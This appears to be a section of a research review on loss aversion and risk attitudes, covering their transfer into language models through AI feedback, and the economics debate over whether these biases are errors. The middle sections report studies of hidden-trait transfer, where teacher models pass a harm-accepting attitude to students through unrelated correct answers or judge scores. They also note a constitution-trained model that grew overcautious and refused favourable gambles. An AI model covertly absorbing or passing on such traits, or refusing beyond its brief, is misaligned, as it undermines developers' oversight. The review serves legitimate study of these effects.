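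The same study supports Horter's finding that training exaggerates a majority. The researchers varied one group's share of the survey answers from 0 to 100 percent. On questions covered by the training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data. This happened with plain fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and GRPO, though GRPO exaggerated least when it was the last training stage. Having the models reason before answering brought their agreement with the larger group close to its actual share.

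Balanced data did not always undo a preference a model had already learned. Further fine-tuning on an even mixture of answers made the models roughly neutral, but direct preference optimisation on an even mixture left their preference nearly unchanged. A developer who finds a bias after training may therefore need labels skewed against it.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested an attitude closer to caution. They used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3 32B to accept a risk of harming people when that risk stood in the way of a goal, and another copy to avoid it. These two teachers and an unaltered one answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three teachers answered correctly, so the student models received only correct answers.

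They then tested the students on scenarios in which an assistant can either pursue its goal or give up some of the benefit to avoid a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
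| Granite 4.1 8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to act when only property was at stake. They seem to have learned general caution more than a specific concern for people. None of the scenarios separates a dislike of losses from a dislike of risk.

Part of the effect came from the about 2 percent of positions in the answers where the two altered teachers would have continued with different words. Leaving these positions out of the training reduced the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Neither paraphrasing the answers with another model nor later preference training on safety data eliminated the effect. The preference training raised harm avoidance in all the students, but students of the harm-accepting teacher stayed below students of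 the unaltered teacher.

The result was less consistent when the teachers were built on Mistral Small. Their attitudes barely affected the Granite student, and Tang and Yen did not establish why.

These findings complicate any test of feedback models. If a policy has trained on text from the same model that later grades it, a bias that appears to come from the labels might come from the text.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

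A feedback model normally judges the policy's answers and doesn't write text for the policy to learn from. Tang and Yen came closer to this setup in a further experiment, in which the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. The Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 28.4 percent of the time when trained with the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8 percent with the harm-avoiding teacher's. The Granite student avoided harm 33.4 and 42.5 percent of the time, respectively. However, the teachers scored every word, which gives a student far more information than a single judgment of the whole answer.

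A judge can pass a bias to a student model even if it gives only a single verdict on each comparison. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that labels from a judge with an assigned preference could shift a neutral student towards that preference. Kim and Choi (2026) studied the same question in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* using GRPO, in which the student receives one score for each text it writes.

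Their students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's model. The researchers gave the judge a favourite animal, either by telling it, for example, that it loved elephants or by fine-tuning it. A text's score was the probability the judge assigned to it. For each student, they also trained a twin from the same starting point with a judge that preferred another animal, and compared how probable the two animals' names became. They needed the twin because students change a great deal during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference.

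In 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, the student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's. Two other combinations failed a preliminary check. The shifts were small, typically changing the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names by about 7 percent. The animals that the students named changed in only two combinations, which could be due to chance. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges, and the transfer disappeared, which shows that this part caused it.

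The effect also disappeared when the judge came from another model family or was larger. These judges' scores still reflected their preference, but they favoured different strings, and raising the probability of those strings did not move the student's preference. Kim and Choi then replaced the judges' animal preferences with preferences for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the students' preferences had shifted in six of twelve combinations, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two.

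Using a feedback model from another family may not prevent a choice bias from spreading. Random syllables have no meaning that a student could learn from, so a trait can pass only through quirks that the two models share. But if a loss-averse feedback model rewards financial advice that recommends savings accounts, any student can learn to recommend them from the meaning of the advice. The syllable experiments are more relevant to developers who hope to prevent a bias by removing questions about money from the feedback data, because a weak effect might remain when the feedback model and the policy share a base model.

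### Training an attitude to risk directly

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) measured the loss aversion coefficient, λ, before and after preference training. They used Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 400 invented people, each with a short biography.

Each model classified every person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers then paired a statement that fitted the classification with one that did not. For a risk-loving person, the preferred statement might be about the thrill of a bet, and the rejected one about choosing safer options. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The statements came from an existing collection, but the model's judgments determined which one was preferred, so this was a simple form of AI feedback.

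Finally, the models played new characters and chose between gambles and sure amounts. The table shows the fitted λ for four kinds of character.

| Character's attitude | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk with gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Seeks risk with gains, avoids it with losses | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
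| Avoids risk with gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Every change was in the intended direction, but the curvature for gains hardly changed. The training pairs contained statements about risk but no gambles, so the models applied what they had learned to a different kind of task.

The changes are smaller than those in Llama's λ, because the curvature for losses changed at the same time. For the most cautious character, λ rose by 72 percent, from 0.32 to 0.55. But the weight of a 100-dollar loss relative to a 100-dollar gain, calculated from λ and both fitted curves, rose by only about 29 percent, from 0.28 to 0.37. So even after training, Llama's cautious characters gave a loss much less weight than an equal gain. OLMo's λ stayed close to 1.

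The models always played a character, so the results do not show whether their own default choices changed. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on randomly matched statements. Llama had labeled 94.5 percent of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5 percent of the men. The researchers point to studies in which women are more risk-averse on average, but an average difference does not justify putting nearly all women in one class. Preference training on these labels would reinforce that judgment about women along with the intended one.

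Written principles can also set an attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted agents that would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing much more. They wrote a constitution for such an agent and specified how risk-averse it should be with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this utility values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at about 38 dollars.

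The training used no labels. One copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored the words that a second copy, without the constitution, wrote in response to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. Two Gemma 4 models learned to choose almost as the prompted copies did, although the training excluded menus of gambles like those in the test. Two Qwen models improved much less on that test. But when the researchers changed its format, for example by replacing probabilities with words, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format.

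Statements of character in the constitution, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made things worse. As side effects of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model refused even gambles that the utility function favours. Writing caution into a constitution may therefore make a model more cautious than the developer intended.

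This is risk aversion, which is easy to confuse with loss aversion. An agent with this utility would refuse an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100, which it values at about −39 dollars, and so would the median student of 1992. The agent would accept an even chance of winning 15 dollars or losing 10, which it values at about +1.70 dollars. The student would still refuse, because the 1992 formula gives the same decision at any scale. Testing a trained policy with both large and small stakes would help show which attitude it had learned.

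### The missing test for loss aversion

No published study appears to have traced loss aversion from a feedback model's own labels into a trained policy, though each experiment above covers part of that path.

| Study | Source of the trait | What the trained model learned from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horter and colleagues | Labels biased by the researchers | Preference labels | A feedback model that produces the bias, and a separate analysis of loss aversion |
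| Christian and colleagues | Base model of the reward model | Identical preference labels | A trained policy and any measure of losses |
| Liu and colleagues (survey opinions) | Teacher trained on one group's answers | Answers to unrelated tasks | Preference labels from the teacher and any measure of losses |
| Tang and Yen | Teacher trained to accept or avoid harm | Unrelated answers, or scores for each word | Verdicts on whole answers and any measure of loss aversion |
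| Kim and Choi | Judge with an assigned preference | One score for each text | A trait that concerns risk |
| Liu and colleagues (risk statements) | Model's classification of invented people | Preference pairs of ready-made statements | A comparison of answers by the feedback model, and the policy's choices without a character |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Written constitution | Scores for each word | A bias that nobody requested, and a test that separates loss aversion from risk aversion |

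Feedback models can have preferences, labels can carry them, and preference training can change λ, but evidence for one of these steps is weak evidence for the next. Even within Kim and Choi's experiment, the judge's preference was detectable in its scores in 45 of the 46 valid combinations, while the student's preference clearly moved towards it in only 17.

The missing test could use the same experiment's twin design, with two copies of a policy trained on a feedback model's labels for questions about money. One copy would learn from the model's ordinary labels, and the other from its labels after researchers had neutralised its treatment of losses. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several random seeds and with reward models built on more than one base, because Christian's results show that the reward model can add a preference of its own.

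## Whether loss aversion and probability weighting are mistakes in people

Whether a model should share people's loss aversion depends partly on whether people would be better off without it. A person who refuses a favourable bet may have a settled dislike of losing money or may have misjudged what the bet is worth, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Since 2024, economists have argued about an experiment that tries to distinguish these explanations by removing the risk from gambles and leaving the rest unchanged.

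### A lottery and its riskless mirror

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held 25 dollars each and 90 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, participants received the contents of one box opened at random, so they had a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars. Under the mirror rule, they received the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which was 2.50 dollars for certain. They valued each set by choosing between it and sure amounts that rose a dollar at a time.

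A person can sensibly pay more than 2.50 for the lottery, perhaps because long shots are fun. Prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters gives it a value of about 3.70. But the mirror pays exactly 2.50, so anyone who values the mirror at 3.70 is making a mistake.

These mistakes followed what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. In the lotteries, participants overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones. They treated small chances of a loss as worse than their average cost, and large chances as less bad. Prospect theory explains this pattern mainly by probability weighting. Among the 184 online participants in the main experiment, the pattern was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, although mirrors contain no probabilities to weight.

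To test loss aversion, Oprea offered a choice between nothing and a set of boxes, half holding a gain and half holding a loss of 10 dollars. The gain rose in steps of two dollars. In the lottery, refusing at a gain of 16 dollars and accepting at 18 implies a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, of about 1.7. In the mirror, the same refusal turns down a certain 3 dollars, the average of 16 and −10. Participants' average λ in the lotteries was between 1.5 and nearly 2, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong in the mirrors. They could not have been avoiding a loss there, because every mirror with a gain above 10 dollars pays a positive amount.

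A general dislike of even-odds gambles could also look like loss aversion. Oprea therefore compared these sets with even-odds sets that contained only gains or only losses. The average participant gave up $3.02 more in expected earnings when a lottery mixed gains with losses, and $3.22 more when a mirror did. Mixing gains with losses affected people's valuations whether or not they faced risk.

### From the match to a verdict of error

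The argument that lottery choices contain mistakes has four steps:

1. People misvalue mirrors in the same pattern as lotteries.
2. Mirrors carry no risk, so an attitude to risk cannot cause the pattern there.
3. The pattern has largely the same cause in lotteries.
4. Lotteries and mirrors are both complex, in that people have to combine many parts into one value, so the cause is probably a response to this complexity.

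If this is right, people's valuations of lotteries reveal little about how much they dislike risk or loss. Oprea denies that lottery choices measure these attitudes reliably, but does not deny that people have them.

The same people showed the pattern in both tasks, which is the main evidence for a common cause. Participants' average tendencies in mirrors and lotteries had a correlation of 0.62, and 75 percent of participants said they had used the same or a similar strategy for both. Only 14 percent showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to cause the pattern, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and rely on rough rules instead.

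Results in mirrors matched those in lotteries less closely for loss aversion than for the fourfold pattern, especially among 113 students who played for five times the stakes. In that group, apparent loss aversion was 54 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, while the fourfold pattern was 82 percent as strong. If the share of loss aversion that appears in mirrors were entirely error, correcting for it would reduce a λ of 2 to about 1.2 in the main sample and about 1.5 among the students. But Oprea warns against treating mirrors as a direct measure of the errors in lotteries, because the two may not be equally hard to value.

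The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it according to their attitude to risk, even though a mirror carries no risk.

### The participants who failed the comprehension questions

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) argue that this confusion explains the result. Before the tasks, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 percent got at least one wrong. Among the other 25 percent, the median valuation of mirrors was their expected value, while the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory. Most people in this group therefore seem to have cared about risk.

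Many participants also gave valuations that make no sense under either rule. In Oprea's data, 21 percent valued a better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90 percent chance of 25 dollars below a 10 percent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Among Oprea's participants who made no comprehension errors, the figure was still 12.4 percent.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. Someone who picks values at random between 0 and 25 dollars will give an average answer of 12.50, far above the 2.50 that the 10 percent mirror pays and far below the 22.50 that the 90 percent mirror pays. This person would seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones without having thought about either. People who answer carelessly about mirrors will often do the same with lotteries, which could also explain the correlation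 between the two sets of answers.

Simonsohn recommends asking people to choose between two options instead, because random choices then split 50:50 and do not produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. According to Data Colada, Wu ran such a test and found that people were more risk seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries.

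### Oprea's reply

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the result disappears only because the critics switched from means to medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task. The correlation between individuals' tendencies in mirrors and in lotteries was also about as strong in this group as in the full sample.

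The two sides' statistics are compatible. If most careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median will be correct and the mean will not. Oprea reports that about 75 percent of all deviations went in the direction of prospect theory, with or without the participants who had made comprehension errors. But careless answers would be similarly lopsided, because someone picking values at random between 0 and 25 dollars would overvalue the 10 percent mirror 90 percent of the time and the 25 percent mirror 75 percent of the time.

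The correlation among participants without errors is harder to dismiss, because they had shown they understood the rules. Some of them may still have lost concentration later, since the group gave nonsensical valuations at about four times the usual rate.

Oprea also objects to using the questions as a test of understanding. They were meant to teach the rules, and participants could not continue until they had answered correctly. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 10 percent of participants consistently answered as if the mirror were a lottery. Oprea thinks wrong answers mostly indicate low effort. Low effort would explain why people who made more errors showed the pattern more strongly in lotteries as well as mirrors, which confusion about mirrors would not predict.

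### Later tests with clearer instructions

In the largest follow-up, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,000 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning 30 dollars, such as 14 dollars for certain or a 50 percent chance of 30. The sure amount was one dollar above the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and one dollar below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about average payouts would take the sure amount half the time.

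The researchers also multiplied both probabilities by 0.2, which changed the example to a 20 percent chance of 14 dollars against a 10 percent chance of 30. This tests for the common ratio effect, a switch towards the riskier option that Itzhak's group measured in models and called the certainty effect. In the riskless versions, both options paid fixed amounts that participants had to calculate.

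The table shows how often people chose the safe option, or its riskless counterpart, before the probabilities were scaled down. The common ratio effect is how many percentage points this share fell after the scaling. The last three rows come from a version that used the same display for risky and riskless tasks, as Oprea did.

| Condition or group | Safe choices, risky | Safe choices, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
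|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices first, descriptions of the options afterwards | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Each option described before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Same display for both | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Same display, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |
| Same display, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 |

Without help, people's riskless choices looked much like their risky ones. When they understood that a task carried no risk, the resemblance almost disappeared, but they remained cautious about real risks. In the condition where people described each option before choosing, they chose the riskless counterpart of the safe option in 71 percent of the riskless tasks they had wrongly described as risky and in 53 percent of the other riskless tasks.

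These findings count against both of Oprea's main defences. If comprehension errors mostly reflected low effort, people who made none should have been less cautious in the risky tasks, but they were slightly more cautious. People who made comprehension errors were also more likely to misunderstand riskless tasks later, even though they had received corrections.

Bernheim and colleagues conclude that confusion was the main reason for the match. They found weaker support for two other explanations. People may have relied on their feelings about a gamble to avoid a calculation, or they may have distrusted their own arithmetic. Neither explanation would show that people were mistaken about real lotteries.

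Another replication, by Li, Liu, Niu and Wang, also tested loss aversion. Wu (2025) describes it in posts on the social network Bluesky. When the researchers read the instructions aloud, more than 90 percent of participants valued mirrors at their expected value. Their lottery valuations still followed prospect theory, including caution about gambles that mixed gains and losses. Without spoken instructions, 61 percent valued mirrors correctly, and the difference between mirrors and lotteries was smaller. Wu is a party to the dispute, but the finding agrees with Bernheim and colleagues' result.

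One can still defend the complexity explanation. A mirror's value is simply its average, so explaining the rule well removes most of the difficulty. A lottery is hard to value even for someone who knows its average, because they still have to decide how much the risk matters to them. Clear instructions could therefore eliminate mistakes about mirrors without reducing mistakes about lotteries. The new results weaken the evidence that lottery choices are mistakes, but do not show that they are what people would want on reflection. Bernheim and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which missed many bad choices in the riskless tasks.

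Researchers can also look for mistakes by asking people how confident they are in their choices. In one experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people who were less than fully confident in a risky choice explained why. For half of these choices, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. A main reason suggested that they might have chosen badly for only 22 percent. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and Graeber defend the study of what they call cognitive uncertainty, or being unsure which decision is best given one's own preferences. For example, they say they are unsure how much of their own money they should hold in shares. Such doubt makes mistakes likely, but researchers cannot tell from it whether someone is taking too much risk or too little.

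### Whether an error would refute prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can misvalue riskless options in this pattern but concludes that Oprea's results confirm both probability weighting and loss aversion, and show that they are irrational. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain the two biases but does not replace them.

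Much of this disagreement is about words. Oprea uses "preference" only for a ranking that reflects a person's real interests, whereas economists usually use it for whatever a person chooses. In Oprea's sense, saying that loss aversion is not a preference means it is a mistake. Many readers understood the claim in the usual sense and concluded that prospect theory was wrong about how people choose. Wakker found that all 35 papers citing Oprea in April 2025 did so approvingly and that none showed awareness of the problem.

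As Wakker points out, Kahneman and Tversky never presented prospect theory as a guide to good decisions. In 1979 they wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the value function on general features of perception, such as the way people notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels. On this view, we should expect similar distortions in tasks that involve no risk.

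This settles what the theory's creators believed, but it does not prove that they were right about loss aversion. Wakker's argument that the mirrors reveal irrationality also requires people to misvalue the mirrors even when they understand the rules, and the later experiments found little evidence of this. Wakker expects experiments with suitable participants, incentives and levels of complexity to show the effect convincingly, but notes that Wu's first attempt did not.

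### How loss averse people are

The size of loss aversion is uncertain, like its cause. The best overall estimate comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which Marks and Vollberg cite. It combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The mean λ was 1.955 (95 percent interval 1.820 to 2.102), somewhat below the classic 2.25.

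Two smaller meta-analyses produced lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an average of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and averages of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of brand choice. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, a person with a λ of 1.31 would accept an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100, while a person with a λ of 1.955 would refuse it.

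The narrow interval around 1.955 describes uncertainty about the average λ, not how much people vary. Economists have classed about a quarter of participants in student samples as gain-seeking, meaning they give gains more weight than losses, and the share is higher outside these laboratory samples. A single human λ is therefore wrong for many people, even if it is accurate on average.

The setting also matters, but it is hard to say which of its features do. Brown and colleagues found that few characteristics of a study were substantially correlated with its estimate. But in Oprea's experiment, loss aversion was weaker when participants stated a value directly than when they chose from a list. If λ were a fixed trait, it should not depend on how people report their values. Some of the variation between published estimates may therefore come from measurement, as it does with language models.

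### What the dispute settles for each bias

The mirrors are no longer good evidence that probability weighting is a mistake. People who understand that a payment is certain mostly value it correctly, but many of them still depart from expected value when the risk is real. The evidence is stronger for large probabilities than for small ones, because the common ratio effect was almost absent at low probabilities in the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues.

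An older reason to suspect an error does not depend on mirrors. A person who knows that a chance is 5 percent but values the gamble as if it were 13 percent violates expected utility theory. Someone who enjoys hoping for a prize could defend paying extra for a lottery ticket, but that defence is less convincing for a pension or a medical treatment, where the person mainly wants a good outcome.

The evidence about loss aversion is more limited. Oprea used only two tasks to measure it, the match with mirrors was weaker even in the original results, and Bernheim and colleagues did not test it. The replication Wu describes suggests that loss aversion persists when people understand the rules, so confusion probably doesn't explain all of it.

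The reference point is arbitrary even for people who understand the rules. Oprea gave participants 15 dollars before the task and they could lose 10 of it, so even those who lost would keep 5. They could have seen the gamble as a choice between gains, but they seem to have treated the 15 dollars as already theirs. Someone who would decide differently if the gamble were described in terms of gains has reason to reconsider at least one of the two decisions. But if losing 10 dollars really would upset them more than winning 16 would please them, refusing the gamble takes account of how they will feel. Mirrors cannot show whether people predict that feeling correctly, because nobody who accepts a mirror with a positive payment loses anything.

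## Whether a feedback model should keep or remove the biases

A developer who finds loss aversion in a set of preference labels has to decide whether to correct it. The case for correcting it runs as follows:

1. Preference labels should record what people would want if they made no reasoning errors.
2. Loss aversion, probability weighting and framing effects are reasoning errors.
3. Developers should therefore correct labels that show these biases.

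Horter and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They assume people hold true preferences that a bias can hide, and try to learn what an annotator would have expressed without the bias. Economists call this preference purification. The approach also depends on the unstated premise that the developer can work out what the error-free preference is.

The case for removing biases is plausible in some situations. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier. Nobody wants to pay more for the same electricity, so a label that favours the more expensive tariff is a mistake, and we can identify the correct label by comparing prices.

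Other cases have no such standard. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. Loss aversion explains the gap, because the sellers thought about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

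### Whether people have an error-free preference

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to recover the originals. But no psychological theory describes such an agent. If people choose whatever catches their attention, for example, attention explains all their choices, and calling some choices correct explains nothing more.

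A thought experiment supports the objection. Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner cares about both health and pleasure, and there may be no way to calculate which matters more. If so, SuperReasoner could also take whichever is displayed more prominently without breaking any rule of reasoning. The display would then still influence Joe's choice after all his errors were removed.

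The philosopher Daniel Hausman questions this criticism in *On the Econ within* (2016). He argues that if Joe generally cares about health and deeply regrets eating sugary food, we can infer a preference for fruit without imagining an inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake at home, when thinking about an expanding waistline, but in the cafeteria Joe might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Treating only the regret at home as Joe's real view assumes that Joe has a hidden ability to weigh health against pleasure correctly.

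Hausman also suggests measuring preferences under unbiased conditions. Infante and colleagues reply that such conditions are hard to define. With some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased. Developers would face the same difficulty if a feedback model ranked one answer above another in a direct comparison but gave the other a higher score when it scored them separately.

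A later defence of purification does not assume an inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of a hypothetical version of the person whose attitudes are consistent with one another and otherwise as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. Intending to choose fruit instead would resolve the conflict. This definition avoids the psychological objection, but Joe could also become consistent by giving up the intention to stay healthy. When two such changes leave him equally close to his real attitudes, the defence uses outside evidence to choose between them, such as the fact that health is generally good for people. A developer who does the same is judging what is good for the user as well as repairing the user's reasoning.

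Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that defenders of hidden preferences face a dilemma. If the preferences are real mental states, everyone who shows a bias is acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are hypothetical, they may be irrelevant. For example, a person who already knew everything might not want to read, but we can't infer from this whether an ignorant person wants to.

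Thoma proposes starting from the person's goals and overriding a choice only when it is clearly a mistaken way of pursuing them. The economist Douglas Bernheim has proposed counting a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with information the person has, and the person would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. If someone's choices conflict but none counts as a mistake, an economist using this test leaves the ranking of the options open. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices.

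A developer could leave a ranking open by dropping the pair of answers from the training data. Labeling the pair 50–50 would instead train the reward model to treat the two answers as equally good.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal an error

Suppose that everyone did have definite, consistent preferences. An observer still could not work them out from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour in every situation, π:

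p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π. For example, a person might refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The table gives four explanations for this refusal, and all of them assign a reward of zero to refusing the bet.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | Expected reward of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher expected reward | Money, with losses counting 2.25 times | 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 225 = −37.5 |
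| Does the same, but mistakes the chance of losing for 9 in 13 | Money | 4/13 × 150 − 9/13 × 100 = about −23 |
| Picks the option with the lower expected reward | To lose money, with losses counting 2.25 times | +37.5 |
| Refuses all such bets automatically | Nothing | 0 |

The loss-averse person and the one who miscalculates would make the same choice on every coin toss with one gain and one loss, because 9/13 is exactly 2.25 times 4/13. Bets with other odds might expose this miscalculation, but a different one could explain the new choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. An assistant that relies on the wrong explanation can serve the person badly. Whatever it does, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible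 amount.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The automatic refuser is very simple, since its program needs little more than a list of what the person does. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Reversing both the person's wants and their way of choosing, as in the third row, adds almost nothing to the program's length. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture, and the result assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

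People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. We cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. For example, refusing a favourable bet expresses a dislike of losses if we assume that people correctly use the probabilities they hear, but it is an error if we assume that they care only about their average winnings.

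A more attractive assumption is that a choice expresses a preference if the person stands by it after seeing the calculation. An experimenter could explain that the bet gains 25 dollars on average and ask again. The person who had miscalculated would accept, and the loss-averse person would still refuse. However, people do not always reach a stable answer on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

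### Framing effects

The case for removing a bias is strongest for framing effects. If two descriptions refer to the same outcomes, a preference between outcomes cannot explain why people choose differently. In McNeil's cancer study, people who read mortality figures chose radiation more often than people who read survival figures, although both sets of figures described the same outcomes.

The way a choice is framed can carry information. A surgeon who mentions that 90 of 100 patients survive may be hinting that the operation is a good idea, and a user who asks about the chance of dying may be revealing a particular fear. Responding to such hints is reasonable. Infante and colleagues point out that decision theory has no neutral rule for deciding when two options are the same, so a customer may regard cake at the front of the counter and cake at the back as different things. It is harder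 to believe that a patient would, on reflection, want their treatment to depend on whether the doctor gave the survival rate or the death rate.

When the wording conveys nothing new, a feedback model should recommend the same treatment under both descriptions. McNeil's study does not settle which treatment that should be, because neither group's answers are the unbiased ones. If a developer converted every question into mortality figures, the labels would be consistent but would all have the same slant. Showing the feedback model both descriptions together is fairer, and the developer can drop the pair if the verdict still depends on which comes first. The labels can still reward a gentler tone for a frightened patient, provided the tone does not change the treatment.

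### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is harder to classify, because losing money may really feel worse than failing to win it. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a correction for professionals who must decide for someone else, such as a doctor whose unconscious patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's answers, keeps the curvature of the value function, sets the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 1 and replaces the weighted probabilities with the real ones. With the 1992 median parameters, this raises the value of the 150-or-100 bet from about −24 to about +12, so the professional would accept a bet that the client had refused.

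Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, objects that λ may measure something the client cares about. Two people can make identical choices, and therefore have the same fitted λ, even though one cares only about money and the other also values the chance of avoiding any loss. Correcting λ might help the first person, but it would ignore one of the second person's goals. Bleichrodt and colleagues exempt from correction people who have intrinsic reasons to give losses more weight, but choice records do not show who those people are.

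Even if λ had nothing to do with a person's goals, the correction would go too far, because it also removes any general caution about risk. Thoma illustrates this with the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. A cousin who values cookies the same way prefers the gamble. Neither is making a mistake, so a helper who gambled on the Cookie Monster's behalf would replace one reasonable attitude to risk with another.

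Thoma recommends a smaller correction for those who accept expected utility theory. It uses the version of the theory that best fits the person's actual choices, which can preserve much of their caution. For example, an agent with the utility function that Dhoot and colleagues used refuses the 150-or-100 bet but accepts the same bet at a tenth of the stakes. Such a correction could keep a person's refusal of the large bet and reverse only their refusal of the small one.

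A developer has no general reason to treat loss aversion as an error. Refusing a bet out of loss aversion is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the bet or would accept it after seeing the same amounts described as gains.

### Probability weighting

At the 1992 settings, a 1 percent chance of a loss counts as about 4 percent. Infante and colleagues doubt that this reflects a false belief. People who have just read that a chance is 1 percent will say it is 1 percent if asked. They know the probability but do not use it as expected utility theory requires.

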